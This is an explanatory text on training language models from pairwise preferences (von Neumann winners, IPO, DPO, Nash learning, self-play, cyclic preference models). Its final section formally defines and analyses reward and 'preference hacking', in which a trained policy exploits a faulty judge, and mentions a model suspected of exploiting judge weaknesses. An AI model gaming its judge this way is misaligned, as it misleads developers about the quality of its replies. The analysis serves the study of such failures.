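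A stricter test is whether a method gives only replies from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of replies in which every member beats every reply outside the group. In the running example, the Smith set contains all three replies. If developers added a fourth reply that narrowly lost to each of them, the set would stay the same, and a good method should never give the fourth reply. Shi and colleagues show that, for functions continuous at one half, the solution stays inside the Smith set exactly when Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) and Ψ(t) is below Ψ(½) for every t below one half. The plain win probability and the log odds, log(P/(1 − P)), both meet these conditions. The log odds equal the reward gap when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

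The best policy excludes the same replies under each of these payoffs, but how often it gives the rest differs. With log odds, the share of a in the running example rises from 57% to 64%. With a payoff that depends only on which reply the majority prefers, each reply gets a third. The win probability is easy to justify, because the guarantee is then about how often people prefer the model's replies.

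Shi and colleagues' conditions also apply to learned judges, because a judge's estimate is a distorted version of the true preference. If the judge has the right majority on every pair, training still finds the Condorcet winner even when the judge's percentages are wrong. For training to stay inside the Smith set, the judge's probabilities must also add up to one when the two replies swap places. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this. The faulty judge in the running example meets this condition but has the wrong majority on a and c.

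They also study *preference matching*, which requires the model's output to match a target policy that fully reflects the diversity of people's preferences. If two replies have 70% and 30% support, a natural target is to give them 70% and 30% of the time. They prove that no smooth and learnable payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite reply, produces the 70–30 split, but it requires data on people's favourites among all the replies. It also fails composition-consistency.

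### Objections to the von Neumann winner

Critics can object that the von Neumann winner depends on how many people prefer one answer to another, and ignores how strongly they prefer it. Suppose that, of the five people choosing colours, the three who like blue best value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. The average value of blue is 0.6 and that of red is 0.94, so red looks like the better answer, yet the von Neumann winner is blue. Brandl and colleagues note that a maximal lottery maximises total welfare if each person's preference counts equally strongly on every pair, but that condition doesn't hold in this example.

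However, the comparisons contain no evidence of this. If the same three people valued red at only 0.1, they would make the same choices, and red's average would fall to 0.46. RLHF happens to choose red in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Gölz and colleagues that compares methods by their worst-case *distortion*, the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method achieves. The theorem assumes that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with those rewards multiplied by η. The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the reply they value more.

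For large η, every method that sees one comparison per person has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2, and the von Neumann winner achieves that bound. Unanchored training on a Bradley-Terry reward has a worst case of at least about η, which is twice as bad. The result for the von Neumann winner also holds for anchored Nash learning, compared with policies that move no further from the reference policy. These bounds favour the von Neumann winner over Bradley-Terry training but offer users only modest reassurance, because a distortion of η/2 is a large loss when η is large. Halpern and colleagues suggest that developers collect richer data. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify how different kinds of preference are distributed in the population, and response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

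Others may dislike a model that chooses its answer at random. Brandl and colleagues accept that a lottery would be highly controversial for a presidential election but think it more acceptable for choices a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. A chatbot is closer to the lunch case, because it answers similar prompts many times and already samples its replies. The lottery also randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner. Across several models of voters' preferences with up to 30 options, it chose among fewer than four of them on average.

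Never randomising also has a drawback. In the running example, the safest single reply, c, wins at least 40% of comparisons against any rival, while the mixture wins at least 50%. The objection to randomising is strongest for questions with a correct answer. If a judge is as inconsistent as the models that Chawla and colleagues asked about city populations, a policy trained to satisfy it could mix right and wrong answers, even though people do not disagree about the facts.

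Unlike exact copies, near-duplicate replies can affect the result. Suppose the running example gains c', a paraphrase of c that does equally well against a and b, and 50.1% of people prefer it to c. Then c' gets the entire 2/7 that c had, and c gets nothing. This is harmless if the two replies say the same thing.

A near tie between different answers is more troublesome. If 51% of people prefer x to y, the winning policy always gives x. Adding a paraphrase of y that 51% prefer to x, and that people also slightly prefer to y, makes the winning policy switch to the paraphrase, because it does two percentage points better than y against x. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can shift the lottery however close the copies are. But adding a variant that does no better than the original against any opponent leaves the shares of the other replies unchanged, a property that Khalaf and colleagues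 prove for their generalisation of maximal lotteries.

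## How do the training methods use comparisons directly?

To reach the von Neumann winner, a training method must change the opponent as the policy changes. IPO and similar methods skip the reward model but compare the policy's replies with those of one fixed opponent. In the running example, they converge to c, although 60% of people prefer a to c. Nash learning and self-play preference optimization change the opponent along with the policy.

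### A fixed opponent

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) presents an objective that covers both RLHF and IPO. The policy gives a reply y, the opponent gives a reply y', and training maximises the average of Ψ(P(y≻y')) minus τ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. It has the same role as in the games that Shi and colleagues studied, but here the opponent is fixed as whichever policy produced the replies in the comparison data. The opponent need not be the reference policy, but the arithmetic is simpler if the two are the same.

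Because μ never changes, averaging over its replies turns each y into a single number:

g(y) = average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) over replies y' drawn from μ

The objective is then ordinary RLHF with g as the reward, so it has the same exact solution with g in place of r. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, g equals the usual reward minus a constant, so RLHF, DPO and this objective all lead to the same policy. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(P) = P, so g(y) is the win rate of y against μ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that running RLHF with this win rate as the reward could solve the IPO objective.

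In the running example, if the reference policy gives the three replies equally often, their win rates against it are 0.47 for a, 0.43 for b and 0.60 for c. With τ = 0.1 the solution gives c 69% of the time, a 18% and b 13%, and with τ = 0.02 it gives c more than 99% of the time. Because c has the highest win rate, it gets the largest share at every value of τ, so the solution never matches the von Neumann winner, which gives reply a most often.

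IPO never computes these win rates. For each recorded comparison it takes the same log-ratio gap as DPO, between the winning reply and the losing one, and minimises the average of

(gap − 1/(2τ))²

Every comparison has the same target, which is for the preferred reply's log ratio to exceed the other's by 1/(2τ). The strength of a preference still affects the result because people disagree. If 70% of people choose b over a, then 70% of the comparisons target a gap of 1/(2τ) in b's favor and 30% target the same gap in a's favor, so the average target is a gap of 0.2/τ in b's favor. When preferences form a cycle, no set of log ratios can match the average gap for every pair. Least squares then gives each reply its average gap against all the others, which equals its win rate against μ, minus one half, divided by τ.

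The result requires both replies in each pair to be drawn independently from μ, and the data to include every reply the policy might give. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three replies, one of which never appears in the comparisons, and show that infinitely many policies then minimise the loss.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a family of losses. It treats reward modelling as classification, where a model sees two replies and predicts which one was preferred. Many convex losses exist for such problems, and each becomes a preference-training method when τ times the log-ratio gap replaces the reward gap. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, gives SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). The exponential loss, used in AdaBoost, gives a method that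 nobody had proposed before.

Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is always the best anchored policy for some scalar reward, namely the reward that minimises the same loss. For the running example, with the three replies sampled equally often and a's reward set to zero, these rewards are:

| Method | Loss, where z is τ times the gap | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
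| IPO | (z − 1)² | 0 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three put c first. The losses do not assume that a reward explains people's choices, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a single number per reply assumes a total order. They suggest that one might need a different target, such as a Nash equilibrium, where no such order exists.

IPO and DPO favoured different replies in an experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, but the result probably depends on which pairs they sampled or how long they trained. Of the four replies, the first three were preferred in a cycle, and the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. With τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth reply and DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time. The researchers attribute DPO's choice to that lopsided pair. But a Bradley-Terry fit to equally sampled replies ranks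 them by average win rate, which is 0.69 for the fourth reply and 0.50 for the first, so a DPO policy trained to its optimum on balanced data would also favour the fourth. A firmer difference between the methods is that IPO's scores are bounded, so a unanimous preference on one pair cannot override the anchoring, as it can in DPO.

### An opponent that follows the policy

Suppose a developer trains against the uniform reference policy, gets the policy that answers c 69% of the time, and makes that policy the new opponent. The best reply is now a. In the running example, c's advantage comes entirely from beating b, so c has a higher win rate than a only if the opponent answers b more than one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. The new opponent answers b 13% of the time.

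Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent at every step. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that limit how far each step moves.) The opponent is a *geometric mixture* of the current policy π_t and the reference policy:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

Here η is the step size and ∝ means "proportional to". An ordinary mixture would pick one of the two models at random and use its reply, but a geometric mixture multiplies their probabilities, so it seldom gives a reply that either model finds very unlikely. The policy then shifts towards replies that beat this opponent:

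π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ m_t))

Munos and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium of the anchored game when η shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)). Under this schedule ητ equals one at the start, so the first opponent is simply μ, and the first update gives exactly the policy that the fixed-opponent objective gives. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the running example develops as follows:

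| Updates | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 69% |
| 2 | 24% | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 38% | 10% | 52% |
| Limit | 42% | 15% | 43% |

The limit differs from the von Neumann winner (57%, 14% and 29%) because of the anchoring. With τ = 0.02, the limit would be about 54%, 13% and 33%.

Nobody can run this update on a real language model, which has far too many possible replies to list. The practical version, Nash-MD-PG, uses a policy gradient, meaning that it samples replies and makes each one more or less likely according to how well it did. At each step the judge compares the policy's reply y with the opponent's reply y', and the training algorithm changes the log probability of y in proportion to

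P(y ≻ y') − ½ − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))

Subtracting one half reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. It also means developers don't need to train a second network to predict the typical reward, which RLHF often requires.

Suppose the policy in the running example now answers c 69% of the time, with τ = 0.1, and in one comparison it answers c while the opponent answers a. The anchoring term is then about 0.07. A judge that matched people's preferences would return 0.4, giving a signal of −0.17 and making c less likely. The faulty judge returns 0.8, giving a signal of +0.23 and making c even more likely. If people can compare replies during training, developers can use their votes, coded as 0 or 1, in place of the judge's probability. Munos and colleagues note that this avoids errors from a learned preference model.

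The practical version of Munos and colleagues' method takes one gradient step where the theory would solve a whole optimisation problem. Sampling complete replies from the geometric mixture is impractical because it would require adding up the probabilities of all possible replies. Instead, the program runs the policy and the reference policy at every token, averages their log probabilities with weights 1 − β and β, and samples the next token from the result. This does not give the same distribution as mixing whole replies, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference for future work. Developers can tune β separately from τ. With β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and with β = 1 it plays against the fixed reference policy, as in IPO.

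Another method, Nash-EMA, trains the policy against an opponent whose parameters are a running average of the policy's past parameters. It imitates *fictitious play*, an older method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. However, averaging a neural network's parameters does not average its outputs, so the opponent only roughly approximates the mixture of past policies.

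### Why one player is enough

Earlier work on preference games mostly trained two policies against each other, an approach known as dueling. Dueling is often unstable, and with large models it requires keeping two networks in memory. Swamy and colleagues proved that the second policy is unnecessary.

The argument starts from two players that begin with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm. The payoff 2P − 1 is antisymmetric, so swapping two replies only changes its sign. Each player would therefore gain the same amount by switching to a given policy while the other's policy stayed fixed. Because both face the same learning problem, they make the same update, and their policies remain identical at every step. A developer can therefore train a single policy and use it as its own opponent.

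The proof fails if the judge isn't antisymmetric. For instance, a language model that favours whichever reply comes first would give the two players different payoffs. Developers can avoid this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the two results.

For a language model, the resulting update multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy). In the running example, the probability of c rises relative to that of a until the policy gives b less than one time in seven, after which it falls relative to that of a. At the von Neumann winner, every reply wins half the time, so the policy stays the same. A policy elsewhere can circle the winner without settling on it, and Swamy and colleagues' guarantee covers the average of the policies over training. A later section discusses what that means for the model a developer releases.

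One can also describe the method as RLHF with a reward that changes whenever the policy does. Swamy and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF or DPO might also reach the von Neumann winner on average if developers collected fresh comparisons from the current policy and refitted the reward often enough. So when a method that keeps sampling new replies beats one that uses a fixed dataset, the adaptive opponent may not be the reason. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments on why iterated DPO outperforms ordinary DPO and found that a key factor was the explicit preference model it trains to label new replies. Zhang then built a method that fits such a model to a fixed dataset and trains the policy on its predicted probabilities instead of single yes-or-no labels.

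### Versions that avoid reinforcement learning

Several later methods keep the adaptive opponent but replace the policy gradient with a simpler loss. SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) samples several replies per prompt, estimates each one's win rate against the others, and trains the new policy by regression so that log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) matches η × (win rate − 1/2). It is different from the similarly named method by Swamy and colleagues. DNO (Direct Nash Optimization) trains on pairs of sampled replies with a contrastive loss like DPO's.

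INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization) adds anchoring. *Towards General Preference Alignment*, which builds on INPO, writes the update as a geometric mixture of the reference policy and the previous policy, tilted towards replies that beat the previous policy. This matches Nash-MD's update, except that the opponent is the previous policy, not the mixture. Like IPO's loss, INPO's regresses the log-ratio gap towards a fixed margin, so it can learn from individual comparisons without estimating each reply's win rate. MNPO (Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization) has the policy play against several opponents at once, such as its own earlier versions.

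### How a preference model can represent a cycle

The judge limits how flexible an adaptive method can be. If the judge compares replies by giving each a single score, its comparisons can't form cycles, and self-play moves toward the reply with the highest score.

The most direct alternative is a pairwise classifier, which reads the prompt and both replies together and outputs a probability, so its answers need not fit a single ranking. Munos and colleagues built theirs from a language model by prompting it with a text and two summaries and asking which summary is better. They took one number from the model's output, converted it to a probability, and trained the model on 92,820 human comparisons. It agreed with people on about 78% of the test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. This small advantage need not come from capturing cyclic preferences, since the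 classifier can also compare the details of two summaries it sees side by side. Increasing the classifier from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters helped little.

The General Preference Model, proposed by Yifan Zhang and colleagues in 2025, is cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe how it represents each reply by a list of numbers, or vector, and compares two replies by the score

s(y, y') = v(y)ᵀ W v(y')

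where v(y) is the vector for y and W is a fixed *skew-symmetric* matrix, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns changes only its sign. Swapping the replies therefore flips the sign of s. The model converts s to a probability with the same curve as Bradley-Terry, so that s is the log odds of winning, and the two probabilities for a pair always add up to one.

In two dimensions, s depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle from one to the other. If three replies have vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, then with the simplest W each reply beats the next with probability 0.70, forming a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each reply's vector consists of its reward and the number 1, so that s is the difference between the rewards.

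Two dimensions can exactly represent the preferences among any three replies if the vectors can have any length. The General Preference Model gives every vector length one. With that restriction, reproducing the running example takes more than two dimensions, and four are enough. Two are too few because c's margin over b is too large compared with the other two margins.

Yifan Zhang and colleagues also proposed a training method called General Preference Optimization. It shares the abbreviation GPO with the earlier Generalized Preference Optimization of Tang and colleagues, a family of losses with a fixed opponent. Zhang and colleagues' method is instead a form of self-play that uses the score s in place of the win probability, so its payoff is the log odds, one of the alternatives described in the previous section.

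Huang and colleagues found that the embedding model cannot represent some patterns of preference. If the vectors have two dimensions, no reply can beat every member of a cycle. This is because a reply beats only those replies whose vectors lie within the half-turn to one side of its own, and the vectors of a cycle are spread all the way round. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single reply.

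Their May 2026 solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary reward to the score:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + v(y)ᵀ W v(y')

A reply that beats every other reply can then have a high reward. A theorem from earlier work on games shows that the log odds split in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every reply. For people's preferences in the running example, with equal weight on each reply, the scores are −0.15 for a, −0.45 for b and 0.60 for c. The cyclic part adds the same amount, 1.15, to the log odds of b beating a, c beating b and a beating c. For c against a, the scores contribute +0.75 and the cycle −1.15, so the log odds are −0.40 and c has a 40% chance of winning.

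The fixed-opponent objective produces these same scores when Ψ is the log odds and μ is uniform, so in this example training against a fixed opponent discards the cyclic part.

The faulty judge's preferences also have a cyclic part of 0.55, even though they contain no cycle, because the scores outweigh the cyclic part on every pair. A model with a cyclic component can therefore improve predictions even on data where a single ranking orders every pair correctly.

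In the working model, one language model has an output for the reward, another for the vector, and a third that adjusts the strength of the cyclic part to the prompt. Huang and colleagues also limit the reward to a fixed range for numerical stability, which caps how strongly one reply can dominate another. They then train the policy by self-play, starting with the reward part and adding the cyclic part later.

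### What the experiments found

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts. They started every model from the same supervised model and trained it for 10,000 steps. They then compared the models in a round-robin tournament, with PaLM 2 Large choosing the better summary in 2,000 comparisons for each pair of models. Each row below is a Nash-MD-PG model trained with a different share β of the reference policy in the opponent:

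| β | Win rate against the supervised model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The model with β = 0.125 beat every other model in the tournament. The model trained against a fixed opponent did worst. It was trained to beat the supervised model, yet it won less often against that model than any other trained model did, including RLHF. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited weaknesses in the training judge, a possibility that a later section examines. The Nash-EMA models won 47% and 32% of their comparisons with RLHF. They won 48% and 51% when the final model also used the averaged parameters.

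Each win rate has a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points, so the results for β = 0.25 and β = 0.5 are indistinguishable from a tie with RLHF. The margin covers only the sampling of summaries, and differences between training runs would add to it. Those differences may matter, as the dip at β = 0.25 between two clearly better results suggests.

Two features of the experiment also make the comparison with RLHF uncertain. The RLHF model was trained with a reward model and the others with a preference model, and Munos and colleagues warn that the quality of both affects the result. They also chose the anchoring strength for RLHF separately, but gave all the Nash methods the same settings without tuning each one. They say the experiment is meant to show how to implement Nash learning, not to establish that it is better. The evidence on the choice of opponent is stronger, because all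 the models in the table used the same judge and the same anchoring, and performance fell steeply as β approached one.

Swamy and colleagues compared their method, SPO, with reward modelling on simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot move, but did not test language models. Both methods could get new comparisons throughout training, and the reward model kept updating, which made it a stronger baseline than the usual fixed one.

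SPO did best on cyclic preferences. One task had three options and three groups of people whose combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner for various group sizes, while the reward-trained policy always ended up choosing a single option. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot moved across a flat surface, and the preferences over its final position ran in a circle around the starting point. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles of the preferred radius. These positions match the von Neumann winner on average, but the policy kept moving round the cycle.

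SPO did at least as well as a reward model when the preferences came from a true reward, the setting that should suit a reward model best. SPO also did better when the goal was to collect as much reward as possible early while keeping the total for the last quarter of each episode below a limit. The reward model had difficulty representing that limit because it scored each step separately.

When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels at random, SPO performed about as well as reward modelling on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They attribute the gap to SPO passing each wrong label straight to the policy, whereas a reward model averages out errors across many comparisons. They suggest that a learned preference model might narrow the gap. Human comparisons of text are also noisy, so this weakness probably matters more for language models than the good results on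 noise-free tasks.

### The cost of judging pairs

A reward model scores K replies to a prompt in K passes. A pairwise classifier needs one pass for each pair, or K(K − 1)/2 in total, and twice that if developers check both orders to remove position bias. Five replies take 10 or 20 passes instead of 5, and sixteen take 120 or 240 instead of 16. Each pass is also longer, because the classifier reads two replies at once. This extra computation is the main practical argument for embedding models, which process each reply once and then compare vectors with a little arithmetic.

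Adaptive methods also have to generate at least two replies per prompt to compute a single win rate, which Swamy and colleagues list as a limitation. In their control tasks, they avoided this by keeping a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and comparing each new attempt against it. That works when every attempt is at the same task, but a language model's replies answer different prompts, so a reply to one prompt can't serve as an opponent for a reply to another. Nash-MD-PG needs still more computation because it must run the reference model alongside the current one for every token of the opponent's reply.

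IPO and the other fixed-opponent methods avoid all of this by training on comparisons that people have already made. Developers can also combine the two approaches by fitting a preference model to an existing dataset and using it as the judge in self-play. The judge will often have to compare replies unlike any in that dataset, because the policy keeps changing during self-play.

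## What does reward hacking mean when there is no true reward?

Reward hacking usually means that a model's training score rises while its true reward falls. Nash learning and self-play preference optimization assume no true reward, so they need a different definition of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which requires only that the designers intended something. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences. These definitions help people recognise examples but are too loose to use in proofs.

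More precise definitions of reward hacking tend to keep a true reward, even for training methods that have no reward model. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), which studies DPO and similar methods, describes a type of hacking in which poor replies that are rare in the data look better than they are, and the trained policy ends up with a low expected true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses a "proxy gap", the true reward of a reply minus its proxy reward. If people's preferences are cyclic, no single number describes the true worth of a reply, so nobody can compute this gap. A definition for this case has to compare policies with each other.

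### The definition for two reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and it already works by comparison. Two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π' such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

Here J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average total rewards that π earns under each function. If no such policies exist, the two functions are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a proxy can give two policies equal reward when their true rewards differ and still be unhackable. The definition makes no assumption about how training moves from one policy to another, because nobody can predict that reliably.

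Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. A set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy never has a lower true reward, so the proxy and the true reward are unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but has a lower true reward (1 against 2).

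The first proxy is safe only because the robot never chooses rooms at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 point on both measures. One that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic half the time, earns 1.5 true points but only 0.5 proxy points. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

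If two reward functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant, then they rank all policies alike, including ties. The proof is short when a mixture of policies is itself a policy, as it is for a language model that gives one reply per prompt. Some policy must be best under both rewards, and another worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best, and every other policy has a position on that scale under each reward. If a policy's two positions differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other. The positions must therefore match, which makes the two rankings the same. Skalse and colleagues prove the result separately for agents that choose an action at each step, and show that it still holds among only the policies that nearly maximise the proxy,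 or only those that are nearly deterministic.

A proxy can therefore be hackable even if it ranks every reply correctly. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the worst and best replies half the time each averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching to always giving the middle reply raises the proxy score to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1.

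Hacking is easier to avoid when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They find one by gradually changing the original reward until it is about to reverse the order of some pair of policies. At that point the two policies are tied under the changed reward, and a tie does not count as a disagreement. A developer choosing among five finished models is in this situation, and the proxy only has to avoid reversing ten pairwise comparisons.

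Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict", since it also counts harmless cases, such as elaborate behaviour that earns a low proxy reward but a high true reward. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that the proxy would undervalue the solution. They also stress that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a proxy and true reward form a hackable pair.

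### A hackable pair of preferences

The definition carries over to preferences if win rates replace average rewards. A learned preference P̂ and a true preference P* are a *hackable pair* if there are two policies π and π' such that

P̂(π ≻ π') > ½ and P*(π ≻ π') < ½

In the running example, let π always answer c and π' always answer a. The faulty judge gives c an 80% chance of beating a, but only 40% of people prefer c. The two preference functions are therefore a hackable pair. If self-play with this judge moves a model from a to c, the model improves under the learned preference but gets worse under the true one, which is *preference hacking*.

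When each preference probability is one half plus a difference between two scores, this definition is the same as Skalse and colleagues' definition for those scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model the two definitions can differ, because the average reward and the win rate can rank policies differently. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and an overconfident judge doubles all three. Average rewards still rank policies the same way, so the two reward functions are unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But suppose one policy gives the worst reply 60% of the time and the best reply 40% of the time, and another always gives the middle reply. People prefer the first policy's reply 51.4% of the time, while the judge prefers the second policy's reply 53.6% of the time, so the judge is hackable under the definition based on win rates.

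### Which judges are unhackable?

A margin here is a win probability minus one half. A judge and people's preferences form a hackable pair unless the judge's margins are all proportional to people's margins, or the judge or the people are indifferent between all replies. No published paper appears to state this result for learned preferences, so a proof follows.

Margins average over replies just as win rates do, and swapping two replies only changes a margin's sign. The judge's margins and people's margins are therefore both skew-symmetric forms of the kind Fishburn studied. We can list any policy's margins against each single reply. For example, the policy that always answers c has margins of +0.3 against a, +0.4 against b and 0 against c according to the faulty judge, and −0.1, +0.4 and 0 according to people. Suppose that the judge and the people never strictly disagree about any two policies.

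1. Take a policy π that gives every reply at least occasionally, and compare it with rivals close to it. As a rival moves away from π in a straight line, both margins start at zero and change in proportion to the distance. If they were not multiples of each other, there would be some direction in which one rose and the other fell. People's list for π must therefore be the judge's list times some number λ, which cannot be negative, unless the judge's list is all zeros.
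2. The number λ is the same for every policy. Take two policies whose lists, according to the judge, are not multiples of each other. A half-and-half mixture of the policies has the average of their lists, and people's version of that average must again be a multiple of the judge's version. This is possible only if both policies have the same λ. The list of any third policy is not a multiple of at least one of the first two, so it has the same λ as well. Policies with all-zero lists follow by continuity.
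3. Two suitable policies exist whenever the judge has any preference at all. If the judge prefers b to a, the list for b has zero against b and a positive entry against a, while the list for a has a negative entry against b and zero against a. Neither is a multiple of the other, and this stays true if both policies occasionally give other replies. In the language of matrices, a nonzero skew-symmetric matrix has rank at least two.

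It follows that P*(y≻y') − ½ = λ(P̂(y≻y') − ½) for every pair of replies. The proof compares each policy only with nearby policies, so the result also holds within any small region of policies where training can move in every direction.

The closest published result is from *Aggregation Theory for SSB Utility Functionals* (Fishburn and Gehrlein, 1987), and *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) restates it. If every tie under one skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) preference relation is also a tie under another, the second relation is the same as the first, its reverse, or complete indifference. This condition concerns ties, whereas hackability concerns strict disagreements, but both results show how completely a few comparisons between mixtures determine such a relation.

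Some errors keep the margins in proportion. If each label in an unlimited dataset has a 10% chance of being flipped, every margin shrinks to 80% of its true size. The judge then gives b a 66% chance against a instead of 70%, but it never prefers the wrong policy. Most errors are less uniform. A Bradley-Terry reward for 50 replies has 49 independent gaps to get right, up to a common scale, while a general preference function has 1,225 separate margins to get right.

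A judge can get the majority right on every pair and still be wrong about which policy people prefer. Suppose a judge in the running example reports that b beats a, c beats b and a beats c, each 60% of the time. Compare a policy that answers a two-thirds of the time and b one-third with a rival that always answers c. The judge gives the mixture a 53% chance of winning, but only 43% of people would prefer its reply. This error can also harm the trained model. The von Neumann winner under the judge's preferences gives each reply a third of the time, but people prefer c to that policy's reply 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues' result on majorities implies that such errors do less damage when a Condorcet winner exists.

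When a model answers many prompts, a judge can identify the better reply to each one and still prefer the worse policy. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better reply to one prompt and 70% prefer the better reply to another, but the judge swaps these figures. One policy answers well on the first prompt and badly on the second, and its rival does the opposite. If the prompts are equally common, the first policy's true win rate is 45%, but the judge estimates 55%. The judge's preference margins therefore have to be on the same scale across prompts.

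It is again easier for a judge to be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. If developers compare only the three policies that always give a single reply, a judge is unhackable as long as it never prefers the less popular reply, so a judge that called a and c equally good would qualify. But that judge becomes hackable if developers add a model that gives a 90% of the time and b 10%, because this model beats c with 55% of people but gets only 46% of the judge's votes. Since language models sample their replies, the result for finite sets applies mainly to choosing between finished models.

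### Why hacking needs two named policies

If a true reward exists, it defines a model's level of performance, and reward hacking means that this level falls. Gao and colleagues' curves, in which the gold score rises and then falls, depend on such a level, but cyclic preferences don't define one. In the running example, a developer can switch a model from always answering a to always answering b, then c, and then a again, and most people will prefer each new answer to the previous one.

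In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) found the same difficulty in training agents to play games. Self-play assumes that a version that beats the latest opponent also beats all earlier ones. This assumption holds in games such as chess, but in a game like rock-paper-scissors a series of local improvements can produce no overall improvement. They represent such a game by the probability that one agent beats another, minus one half, so their analysis applies directly to the preference game. They also warn that an agent that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has observed yet. For instance, if no one had sampled reply a, c would look like a clear improvement on b.

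Cycles also allow hacking to develop without any single harmful step. Suppose training with the faulty judge moves a model from a to b and then from b to c. People agree with the judge about both changes, preferring b to a by 70 to 30 and c to b by 90 to 10. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one would see two large improvements. Yet 60% of people prefer a to c, while the judge prefers c. This could not happen if people's preferences followed a true reward, because a reward that rises at every step is higher at the end than at the start.

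A developer might try to restore a level by measuring every policy against the same opponent. The result then depends on the opponent. The table shows people's win rates for a model before and after training moves it from a to c:

| Fixed opponent | Always a (before) | Always c (after) | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 50% | 40% | worse |
| Always b | 30% | 90% | much better |
| Always c | 60% | 50% | worse |
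| Each reply a third of the time | 47% | 60% | better |
| The von Neumann winner | 50% | 50% | none |

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. A claim that the proxy went up while the truth went down therefore has to name the two policies it compares, such as the model before and after a training run. The move to c is a hack relative to a model that always answers a, but the final model is an improvement over a reference policy that gives the three replies equally often, according to both people (60%) and the judge (73%).

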